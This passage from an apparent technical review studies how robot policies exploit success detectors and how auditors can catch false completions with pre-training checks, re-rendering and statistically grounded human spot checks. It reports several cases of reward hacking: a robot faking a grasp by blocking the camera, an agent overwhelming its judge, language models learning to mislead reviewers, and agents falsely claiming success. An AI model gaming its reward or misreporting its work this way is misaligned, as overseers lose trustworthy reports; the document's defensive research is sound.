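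Luo and colleagues repeated the drawer experiment from a second starting policy and compared each attempt before and after Robometer training. Across five runs, 302 attempts changed from other failures to successes and 189 to wrong-object failures. Far fewer moved between success and wrong-object failure, with 45 going one way and 50 the other. Training mostly turned attempts that achieved nothing into attempts that opened a drawer, and the reward did little to determine which drawer.

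The effect carried over to a real robot arm with a matching cabinet, where the researchers ran the simulation-trained policies without further training. Each group had 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on simulator completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Before the first trial, the researchers chose the gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups as their main measure. The gap was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. The rise in success is less certain on the real robot, since the interval for the Robometer policies' gain runs from −2.5 to 15.9 points.

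### How a good accuracy figure hid the problem

Robometer had looked accurate on the initial policy's attempts, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of .850. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and a coin flip has .5. Against wrong-object failures alone, Robometer's AUROC was .539, with an interval of .45 to .63, which is compatible with chance.

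Both figures can be true because the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all failures}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The initial policy's 512 attempts included 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so $\lambda$ was .17. Against the other failures, Robometer's AUROC was .914, and .17 × .539 + .83 × .914 gives .850. The easy failures dominate the average. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been .76.

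With the second starting policy, the detector did tend to score wrong-object failures above successes. Over 20,992 attempts from that policy and its trained descendants, the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was .372, while the overall AUROC was .813.

To find out what Robometer was missing, Luo and colleagues rescored the same recorded frames with different instructions. When they changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", scores fell to almost zero, so the scores clearly depended on the kind of task requested. But when they named the top drawer instead of the middle one, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (.75) than attempts that had opened the top one (.60). RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. Both models could detect that a robot was opening a drawer, but not reliably whether it was the requested drawer.

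### Which outcomes training makes more common

A wrong-object failure doesn't have to outscore a success in order to spread. The reason comes from a standard model of reinforcement learning, in which training maximizes reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

A large $\beta$ means a heavy penalty and therefore weak optimization. The derivation takes three steps:

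1. The policy that maximizes this objective makes each attempt $\tau$ more or less likely according to its reward: $\pi_\beta(\tau) = \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. (The objective equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi_\beta$.)
2. Adding up the attempts in one class of outcome $c$, such as wrong-object failures, gives the new share of that class:

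$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta} \mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

3. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar{r}_c - \bar{r}}{\beta}\right]$$

where $\bar{r}_c$ is the mean reward of the class and $\bar{r}$ the mean over all the initial policy's attempts.

Under weak optimization, a class's share of attempts grows if its mean reward is above the overall mean. On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes a mean reward of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the mean over all attempts was 0.32. Both classes were far above the overall mean, so their shares grew and the share of other failures shrank.

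When a detector returns only true or false, the mean reward of a class is the share of it that the detector accepts. A failure class therefore grows when its acceptance rate is higher than the overall pass rate. In the previous section's invented example, the detector accepted 90% of the exploitable class and the overall pass rate was 24%, so that class should grow. A class that the detector accepts half the time should grow only until the pass rate reaches 50%. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that models stopped using a trigger word that worked half the time.

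Stronger optimization favours whatever gets the very highest scores, so it then matters whether the detector ranks successes above wrong-object failures. In a more restricted version of the experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the policy's network and let training choose only among 24 fixed noise inputs. In one drawer run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. A success curve would expose this familiar kind of overoptimization, but it can follow a stage that is harder to notice, in which successes and wrong-object failures both rise.

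A stronger penalty doesn't solve the problem, and training less only reduces it, because the rule for weak optimization already predicts growth in failures. In the runs from the second starting policy, wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved further from its starting point, beginning with a rise of 0.7 points at the first.

The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. When the researchers reweighted the initial drawer attempts to match the increase in Robometer's score during training, the formula predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For a reward from a small classifier trained on simulator labels, the formula predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the policies gained 16 points. Reweighting can only change how often the initial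 policy's behaviours occur, whereas training also produces new behaviour and may not reach the optimum.

### The four-step check

The rule gives a check to run before committing to a reward:

1. Run the initial policy once on a fixed set of starting conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

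Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts for this check, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels if its state shows which object moved. On a real robot, a person can label the videos. In recordings of the initial policy's hardware trials, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of .59, compared with .10 across all trials, so the check also reveals the problem on real camera images.

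Deciding which attempts a failure "competes with" takes some knowledge of the policy. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so it is compared with all of them. On the second task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, sits nearby. The initial policy mostly chooses a cube by its position, and when the researchers swapped the two cubes, it mostly kept reaching for the same place. A decoy stack therefore replaces a correct stack and has to be compared with correct stacks only.

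When the cubes were similar in colour, Robometer scored stacks built from the second position higher than stacks built from the first. This difference led to a prediction for each of three training arrangements. With the target in the first position and a near-red decoy in the second, wrong-object stacks should increase because the decoy's position received higher scores, and swapping the two cubes should make them decrease. The third arrangement kept the target in the first position but mixed near-red and blue decoys during training. Robometer gave blue stacks low scores, so the target's position scored higher on average and wrong-object stacks should again decrease.

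All three predictions were correct. The table gives the results for these and the other six studies. The scores are averages over the initial policy's attempts, and the last column shows the share of wrong-object failures before and after training. An asterisk marks a prediction the researchers made after training. The next part explains re-rendering, which is a repair.

| Study | Wrong object | Success | All attempts | Flagged | Wrong-object rate |
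|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer* | .61 | .64 | .32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | .95 | .95 | .79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | .70 | .71 | .63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy, Robometer* | .70 | .63 | .34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | .19 | .61 | .27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | .67 | .55 | .33 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
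| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | .52 | .73 | .34 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, both decoys | .45 | .67 | .30 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy, re-rendered | .01 | .55 | .19 | No | 20% → 0% |

The check was right in all nine studies, seven of which were predicted in advance, but the studies are not independent. After Robometer failed on the drawer task, it was not very surprising that a similar model also failed from the same starting policy. The stacking results are stronger evidence, because the check had to identify the same reward model as dangerous in one arrangement and harmless in the others. In the dangerous arrangement, training on Robometer ended with a rate of wrong-object stacks 68.8 points higher than training on the true outcome, which eliminated them.

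The results in the table also depend on the comparison used. Comparing wrong-object failures with all attempts in every study would have raised two false alarms, both on stacking placements where the decoy stacks then disappeared. The main drawer result would have been missed if the failures had always been compared with successes, which scored slightly higher in that case. An auditor who doesn't know what a failure competes with is safer comparing it with all attempts, since that would have missed nothing here.

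The evidence is limited to two simulated tasks and one real cabinet, with one to eight training runs for each reward. It covers only one kind of failure, which the researchers had defined beforehand.

### Naming failures on self-proposed tasks

Someone had to know that opening the upper drawer was a failure worth counting separately. When a system proposes its own tasks, nobody has thought about a task's likely failures before it appears. A program could detect some wrong-object failures by listing the objects named in the instruction and checking whether anything else moved. But this would miss the loophole in OMNI-EPIC's cleanup task, where the robot could push the right debris against the right bin and leave it outside.

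An auditor doesn't have to define the classes before looking at the attempts, though, because the rule applies to any group of attempts. A group with an above-average mean must contain at least some attempts with above-average scores, so the auditor could watch the initial policy's high-scoring attempts, pick out the failures and sort them into classes afterwards. With a yes/no detector, these failures are the false positives. The auditor would then need to find the low-scoring members of each class, because leaving them out would exaggerate its mean. Luo and colleagues did not test this version, and it can only catch failures that the reviewer notices.

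Testing before training also can't reveal failures that the initial policy never produces. A class of failure that is absent from 512 attempts could still make up about 0.6% of the policy's behaviour (the upper end of a 95% interval). That may be enough for training to reinforce it, and training can also create new kinds of failure.

Open-ended training complicates this check because the initial policy keeps changing. When OMNI-EPIC starts a new task from a policy that solved an earlier one, a check on the original policy does little to predict what will happen next. Repeating the check at later checkpoints would help, and sampling from each family of tasks would keep the amount of labelling manageable.

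The mixture of tasks also complicates testing. In the stacking experiments, training on the near-red decoy alone raised wrong-object stacks to 69%. When training also included the blue decoy, the policy stopped making wrong-object stacks even in the near-red scenes. It was making one choice of position for both kinds of scene, and the blue scenes shifted that choice toward the target. A new batch of self-proposed tasks could shift such a choice away from the target, so testing each task separately can mispredict what happens in the combined run.

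### Taking away the reward for the wrong object

If the check flags a problem, the reward needs to change, but scoring each attempt with both the real instruction and one that names the wrong drawer, then using the difference, made the drawer ranking worse. The AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures fell to .19, because naming the top drawer raised the scores of attempts that had opened the middle one.

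In the repair that worked, the system copies the simulator state at each of the eight reward frames after an attempt, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the frames again and gives them to the same Robometer model. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened only the upper one, the new frames show the middle drawer closed and the upper drawer in its starting position. The new frames still show the robot's own movements.

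On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 ± 4.1 points for policies trained on this reward, and wrong-object failures changed by 1.9 ± 3.7 points, almost exactly as in the control. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, three runs ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the re-rendered policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies, a difference of 13.3 points (interval 3.3 to 23.3). Success was about the same.

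Luo and colleagues showed that rendering the images a second time was not enough. When they did this without the reset, three stacking runs ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks out of 128 attempts. They also tried withholding reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. This was too strict for the drawer task, where the initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Success fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts.

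Re-rendering suits self-proposed tasks in a simulator because it requires only a list of the objects each task names, with no labels or task-specific success rules. However, it removes only one class of failure. A piece of debris leaning against a bin is a named object, so it would stay where the robot left it. Some instructions also don't name every object that has to move. To "make room for the plate", a robot must push other things aside, and resetting them would undo its work before the detector checked the scene. The reset would also hide any damage the robot did to its surroundings while successfully completing a task.

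A classifier trained on some labelled attempts can replace the reward altogether. The researchers trained a small success classifier on 384 drawer attempts, 288 of them from policies they had trained during development. From the second starting policy, training with this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave practically the same result, so the much larger model added nothing measurable. But the classifier works for only one task, and most of its training data came from policies that had already been through some optimization.

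### Collecting hard negatives in advance

*CriticHack* recommends including hard negatives, which are failed attempts that closely resemble success, in a reward model's training data. It specifically recommends attempts that apply the requested action to another object in the scene. Standard robot datasets contain few hard negatives because they consist mainly of demonstrations.

In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) deliberately collected hard negatives before training a real robot on four assembly tasks, including inserting a memory module into a motherboard. For each task, an operator steered the robot by remote control and held down a button whenever the camera showed a success, producing about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images. The hard negatives included parts that were not fully inserted, parts that sat unevenly and, for the memory module, contact with the wrong slot. A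 small classifier trained on these images gave a reward of 1 when its output exceeded 0.85 and 0 otherwise. It stayed frozen while the policy trained.

Policies trained with the full PAKT system succeeded on 98% to 100% of their final test attempts. Johannsmeier and Narang credit the hard negatives with reducing false positives. This is plausible, but they did not compare the classifier with one trained without hard negatives. The operator also stepped in during training whenever the policy lost alignment or behaved badly, so the policy had much less chance than one training alone to learn behavior that the classifier wrongly counts as success.

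The method depends on a person guessing which mistakes the policy will make. For inserting a part into a slot, there are only a few likely near misses, and an experienced operator knows them. An open-ended run would need a similar collection of near misses for every kind of task it generated. It would also need to cover mistakes that no operator thought of, which is why it helps to add hard negatives found during training, as a later section discusses.

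### Setting a stricter threshold

Raising the acceptance threshold is the easiest fix, since it needs only a labelled sample to set the threshold on. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) raised the threshold to filter training data for a robot that stacks blocks, opens books, wipes a whiteboard, scoops snacks and draws circles. Real attempts are slow to run, so they generated synthetic ones with a video model that predicts what the cameras would show. They then used a vision-language model, fine-tuned on labelled real attempts, to classify the synthetic ones, and trained the policy on those classified as successes.

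Asked for a plain yes or no, the model was too generous. The team therefore looked at the probability it gave to the answer "yes" and accepted an attempt only if this was above 0.8. They compared the two methods on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand:

| Method | Successes accepted | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes or no | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
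| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

With the threshold, precision rose from 65% (15 out of 23) to 83% (10 out of 12), but recall dropped from 68% to 45%, so the stricter detector rejected more than half of the real successes. The uncertainty is large because there were so few attempts. The 95% intervals for precision run from about 45% to 81% for the plain answer and from 55% to 95% for the threshold.

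Guo and colleagues could tolerate losing successes because they could generate 500 synthetic attempts per task in each round. The policy's average success rate rose from 46% to 87% over two rounds, compared with 75% for a policy trained only on successful real attempts. They did not train a policy with the looser filter, so we don't know how much the threshold contributed.

The 83% also depends on the sample, in which 22 of the 40 attempts succeeded. If only 5% of attempts succeeded, the same acceptance rates would give a precision of about 7% for the plain answer and 18% for the stricter one. A threshold that suits moderately easy tasks can therefore be much too loose for harder ones.

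*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) proposes a more systematic way to choose the threshold for rewards that measure how well an agent's behaviour matches an instruction. It sets the threshold statistically, so that the detector accepts at least a chosen share of true matches and as few false ones as possible. The agent then receives a single reward of 1 for passing the threshold. Earlier methods kept rewarding the agent, up to a cap, for as long as the score stayed high, so an agent that had found a false positive could exploit it repeatedly. A single reward limits this, although the agent can still earn it again in the next episode. The guarantee about true matches applies only to attempts like those used to set the threshold, and a policy may stop producing such attempts as it trains.

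Stricter thresholds help when the detector gives false positives lower scores than real successes. This seems to have been true of many errors in the VLAW sample, but not of Robometer's on the drawer task. Luo and colleagues ranked the 20,992 attempts from the second starting policy and its descendants by Robometer's score. Among the top 256, 100 were successes and 156 were wrong-object failures. Among the top 16, only 3 were successes. Raising the threshold to keep only those 16 would have reduced precision from 39% to 19%, so a larger share of the policy's training data would have been attempts on the wrong drawer.

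## Human spot checks of claimed completions

Testing before training covers only the failures that the initial policy produces. To catch later ones, people have to keep reviewing what the detector accepts. A spot check is a human review of a sample of claimed completions. For tasks whose outcome the simulator can't determine, spot checks are usually the best available measure of the detector's precision.

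Reviewers can use spot checks to estimate a detector's precision or to look for exploits, and the two purposes need different samples. In a random sample of a checkpoint's claimed completions, the share that reviewers reject estimates the share that is false, but reviewers will spend most of their time on ordinary successes. They find exploits sooner in a targeted sample of suspicious-looking claims, but its rejection rate usually makes the detector look much worse than it is.

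### Choosing what to review

The random sample should come from fresh attempts by a frozen checkpoint, spread over many tasks. A bug in a task's success check affects every attempt at that task, so verdicts on the same task largely repeat each other. If a reviewer checks ten attempts at each of ten tasks, they have to learn only ten tasks, but the sample is less informative. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors on the same task, the variance of the estimate is $1 + (10-1) \times 0.5 = 5.5$ times as large as it would be for independent claims, which makes the 100 reviews about as informative as 18 independent ones.

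Four kinds of claim belong in the targeted sample:

- The highest-scoring claims. Most of Robometer's top-scoring drawer attempts in *CriticHack* were on the wrong drawer. (Such attempts are also useful for retraining, which a later section covers.)
- Claims from new task families, where nobody has yet looked at how the detector behaves.
- Claims from tasks where the pass rate has suddenly jumped. The policy may have learned the skill, or it may have found an exploit.
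- Near-identical attempts, especially when the tasks differ. A policy that has found an exploit tends to repeat it.

Two recent cases illustrate the last kind. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes an agent that learned to fill its tool calls with strings of increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judging it and produced false positives. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model trained on a model's judgements of its own answers. Accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. When the researchers read the outputs, they found formulaic reasoning with stock assurances that the answer was right. Anyone comparing a few dozen outputs would have noticed this pattern, which is easy to miss in a single one.

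A model judge can help choose the targeted sample. For *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a judge read all 1,300 attempts at a set of very long software tasks and gave each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 meant that the agent had taken a first step towards an exploit, such as probing the verifier. A score of 0.85 or more meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. Reviewers can start at the top of such a list. (Disagreement between detectors is another reason to review a claim, as the section on ensembles explains.)

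### Running a review

A review needs enough structure that two people looking at the same attempt would normally reach the same verdict:

1. Before watching the attempt, the reviewer reads the task description and writes down what the finished task must look like.
2. The reviewer watches the whole attempt, ideally from more than one camera angle and with the simulator state available.
3. The reviewing software hides the detector's verdict and score, the checkpoint, and the reason for selecting the attempt. It also mixes in some attempts that the detector rejected, so reviewers can't assume that everything in front of them passed.
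4. The reviewer records a verdict of done, not done or can't tell, and the moment in the recording that supports it. For a failure, the reviewer also records its kind and how hard it was to spot.
5. A second person reviews the attempt without seeing the first person's answers.

The first step borrows from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model-based verifier for agents that use web browsers. When a model wrote its criteria and scored the attempt in one pass, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done, so the researchers had it write the criteria from the task alone. People may well make the same mistake after watching a confident but wrong attempt.

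Rosset and colleagues also separate two judgements that reviewers easily merge. The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score records how well the agent worked, ignoring obstacles it couldn't control. An agent that finds the right product and then meets a login wall gets full process credit but fails on outcome. Only the outcome counts towards precision. They check separately for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, because criteria written in advance rarely cover them. In a simulator, recording whether the task was possible is also useful, since a claimed completion of an impossible task points to a faulty check.

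Two cases in *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-use agents, show why the reviewer needs the full record. In a drawing task, the agent repeatedly failed to insert an image and then saved the file, and the successful save hid the earlier errors. In another task, the agent's commentary suggested that it had run a required command, but the command never appeared in the terminal. Hiding the commentary until the reviewer gives a verdict would remove that source of error.

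When two reviewers disagree, they should discuss the recording, and a third person should decide if they still can't agree. Their original answers need to stay on file, because they contain information about how reliable the reviewers are. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this when most claims are real. If two reviewers each rejected 10% of claims at random, they would still agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

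$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For these reviewers, 90% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.44. Three software engineers who checked coding-agent attempts for *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reached 0.82. They recorded whether each attempt contained a reward hack, what type it was and how difficult it was to detect, which is close to what a spot check needs.

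The estimated share of false completions should account for claims that reviewers can't decide. If reviewers find 12 false completions in 100 claims and can't decide another 5, the share of false completions in the sample is between 12% and 17%. A large undecided share usually means that the recording is missing something, such as a view inside a bin.

Reviews should follow the schedule of frozen checkpoints. A jump in the pass rate or a new task family justifies an extra targeted review between scheduled ones. The later section on running the checks together covers how to divide a fixed budget between the two samples.

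### How many checks

Suppose reviewers reject 12 of 100 randomly chosen claims. The Wilson interval gives the range of true values that fits this result:

$$\frac{\hat{f} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{f}(1-\hat{f})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{f}$ is the observed share of false completions, $n$ is the number of reviews, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 7% to 20%, so precision could be anywhere from 80% to 93%. The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly when false completions are rare. If reviewers find none, it gives an interval of zero width.

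With no false completions in $n$ reviews, the 95% upper bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. Some sample sizes:

| Claims reviewed | 95% interval if reviewers reject 12% | Upper bound if they reject none |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% to 24% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 7% to 20% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 8% to 17% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 9% to 16% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 10% to 14% | 0.3% |

The last column also gives the smallest share of claims that an exploit can make up and still have a 95% chance of appearing in a random sample. If an exploit makes up 1% of claims, reaching that chance takes $\log 0.05 / \log 0.99$ checks, which rounds up to 299. This assumes that reviewers recognize the exploit whenever they see it. If they recognize it only half the time, they need 598 checks. Random sampling therefore takes many checks to find an exploit while it is still rare.

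Detecting a change between two checkpoints also takes many reviews. If the share of false completions rises from 12% to 20%, an auditor needs about 330 reviews at each checkpoint for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With only 100 at each, the auditor could easily mistake the rise for noise. An auditor with a small budget can pool reviews from neighbouring checkpoints, but will notice the change later.

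### Using the targeted sample in the estimate

Labels from the targeted sample can contribute to the precision estimate if the auditor knows each claim's chance of selection. Inverse-probability weighting counts a claim that had a 1 in 20 chance of selection as 20 claims:

$$\hat{f} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $N$ is the total number of claims, $y_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ is false and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the auditor would select it. In this invented example, a suspicion score flags 200 of 2,000 claims:

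| | Claims | Reviewed | Chance of selection | Found false | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 1/2 | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 1,800 | 90 | 1/20 | 9 | 180 |
| Total | 2,000 | 190 | | 49 | 260 |

Reviewers rejected 49 of the 190 claims they checked (26%), but the weighted estimate is 260 false completions out of 2,000 claims (13%). Most of the rejected claims came from the flagged group, but more than two-thirds of the estimated false completions were in the unflagged group.

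The method fails if some claims had no chance of selection, since no weight can represent them. It also fails if reviewers pick claims by browsing, because the selection chances are then unknown. Very small chances make the estimate sensitive to single draws. Here, each false completion found in the unflagged group moves it by a full percentage point. Auditors who don't want to track selection chances can estimate precision from the random sample alone and use the targeted sample only to find exploits.

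### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The calculations so far treat reviewers as infallible. Rosset and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of web-agent attempts on which expert labellers agreed with each other 89.3% of the time, so at least one of them was wrong on roughly a tenth of the attempts. If reviewers catch a share $c$ of false completions and wrongly reject a share $w$ of real ones, the rejection rate is $r = fc + (1-f)w$, where $f$ is the true share of false completions. Solving for $f$ gives

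$$f = \frac{r - w}{c - w}$$

Suppose reviewers reject 12% of claims and wrongly reject 5% of real completions. If they catch 80% of false completions, about 9% of claims are false, from (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05). If they catch only 50%, the figure is about 16%, from (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05). The correction also widens the interval. With 100 reviews, the interval for the rejection rate is 7% to 20%, which gives a false-claim rate of roughly 3% to 20% in the first case and 4% to 33% in the second.

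Wrongful rejections have a large effect on the estimated share of false claims because most claims are real. With the same 80% catch rate and 12% rejection rate, only about 3% of claims are false if reviewers wrongly reject 10% of real completions instead of 5%, and 15% are false if they wrongly reject none. Wrongful rejections are easier to reduce than missed false claims, because reviewers reject only about a dozen of every 100 claims and a second person can look closely at all of them.

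An auditor can estimate reviewers' catch rate by mixing known false completions into the review queue and counting how many they catch. These can come from tasks where simulator state settles the outcome. Comparing two reviewers' findings on the same attempts also gives a rough estimate, without any known cases. If one finds 9 false completions, the other finds 8, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is $9 \times 8 / 6 = 12$. Together they found 11, so they probably missed one. But this assumes that they miss things independently. Two careful reviewers may well miss the same failures, and then the method underestimates the total.

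Epidemiologists have long used the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) showed that it can fail when an evaluator reuses old error rates. The correction's denominator, $c - w$, measures how well a judge separates good answers from bad ones. On biology questions, it was 0.53 when one judge graded a Qwen model and 0.18 when the same judge graded a Gemma model. Applying one model's error rates to both could reverse the result, making the better model appear worse with high confidence.

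Training can reward a policy for failing in less obvious ways, so its later checkpoints may fail differently from its earlier ones. The known false completions in the review queue should therefore come from the current checkpoint. Using clumsy failures from the start of training would overstate how well reviewers detect false completions.

### Stretching human labels with a model judge

A second model can judge thousands of claims in the time it takes a person to review a few. Its verdicts are biased, but a small set of human labels can measure the bias and remove it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Let $J_u$ be the share of unreviewed claims that the judge passes. On the claims that people have reviewed, let $J_r$ be the share that the judge passes and $H$ the share that people pass. The estimate of precision is

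$$J_u - (J_r - H)$$

Suppose the judge passes 82% of 5,000 unreviewed claims. On 200 other claims it passes 83%, while people pass 81%. The judge's pass rate is two points too high, so the estimated precision is 80%.

The success detector's verdict can't serve as the judge here because it is "yes" for every claimed completion, so it can't show which ones are false. The judge has to be another model, or the method can use the detector's score if the detector produces one.

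A refinement multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor $\lambda$, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

$$H + \lambda\,(J_u - J_r)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is the human average alone, and with $\lambda = 1$, it is the plain method. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes/no labels and large samples, the best $\lambda$ gives the smallest variance any estimator of this general kind can achieve. They also proved that even the plain method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

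How much this saves depends on the judge. Their variance formulas give the following results for 200 human labels and 5,000 unreviewed claims when true precision is 80%:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Margin, plain method | Margin, best $\lambda$ | Human labels needed for the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points | 200 |
| Passes 95% of real and 30% of false completions | 90% | ±4.5 points | ±4.1 points | 357 |
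| Passes 70% of real and 40% of false completions | 68% | ±7.6 points | ±5.4 points | 213 |

The weaker judge adds almost nothing, and with the plain method, using it gives a worse estimate than ignoring it. Judges can realistically be this weak on some tasks. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of 39,716 choices between two chatbots' answers. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, and using the judge only in those cases.

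*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods also assume nobody used earlier results to choose what people label, so an auditor can't simply add labels from a targeted sample. The paper develops a version for rankings that allows adaptive choices. Prediction-powered inference moves the judge's estimate towards what reviewers would have said about all the claims. If reviewers miss half of the false completions, the estimate has the same error, and the auditor still has to correct for it.

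### When a failure fools people as well

Optimization can produce behaviour that people also misjudge. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a summary of work with DeepMind, people repeatedly compared two short clips of a simulated agent and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The system learned a reward from these choices and trained the agent on it. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, which solved that particular problem. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, adds that people had seen the robot from only one perspective. A second camera would probably have exposed the trick too.

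Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect with paid reviewers. They trained language models on rewards that imitated human approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and reviewers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and reviewers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table gives the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

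| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazy. But the wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test a reviewer thought of.

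An effect like this can hide a fall in precision. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 5% of real completions, and the share of false completions they catch falls from 70% to 52%, as it did in the programming task. If false completions grow by half, from 10% to 15% of all claimed completions, the rejection rate only rises from 11.5% to 12.1%.

How far these results apply to ordinary training is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the reward models in the question task never saw the passage. The model in training saw a version cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. It could hardly learn to be right, so the main way left to earn reward was to be persuasive. In the programming task, about 35% of the prompts were also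 cut short. When they reran the question task with the general reward, a newer model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. Reward hacking was also absent when they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, although the model then learned very little.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism makes the result a much weaker forecast for well-run language model training. The criticism matters less for success detectors, because a detector that sees one camera image per second also grades with part of the evidence missing, and a policy may be training on tasks it can't yet do. Reviewers in the original study did worse under roughly these conditions.

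Reviewers who only measure precision are safer than the people in either experiment, because the policy isn't training on their verdicts. But a failure that fools the detector may also fool them, especially if the detector learned from human labels on the same camera views. The obvious defence is to give reviewers evidence the detector lacks, such as extra camera angles and simulator state. That evidence, and enough time to review it, should help more than asking a third person to watch the same misleading video.

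### Using cheap classifiers to find false completions

A model judge may not be the best way to choose claims for review. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, where an agent reports that it completed a task but the records show that it didn't. These claims come from the agent instead of a detector, but the reviewer has the same problem.

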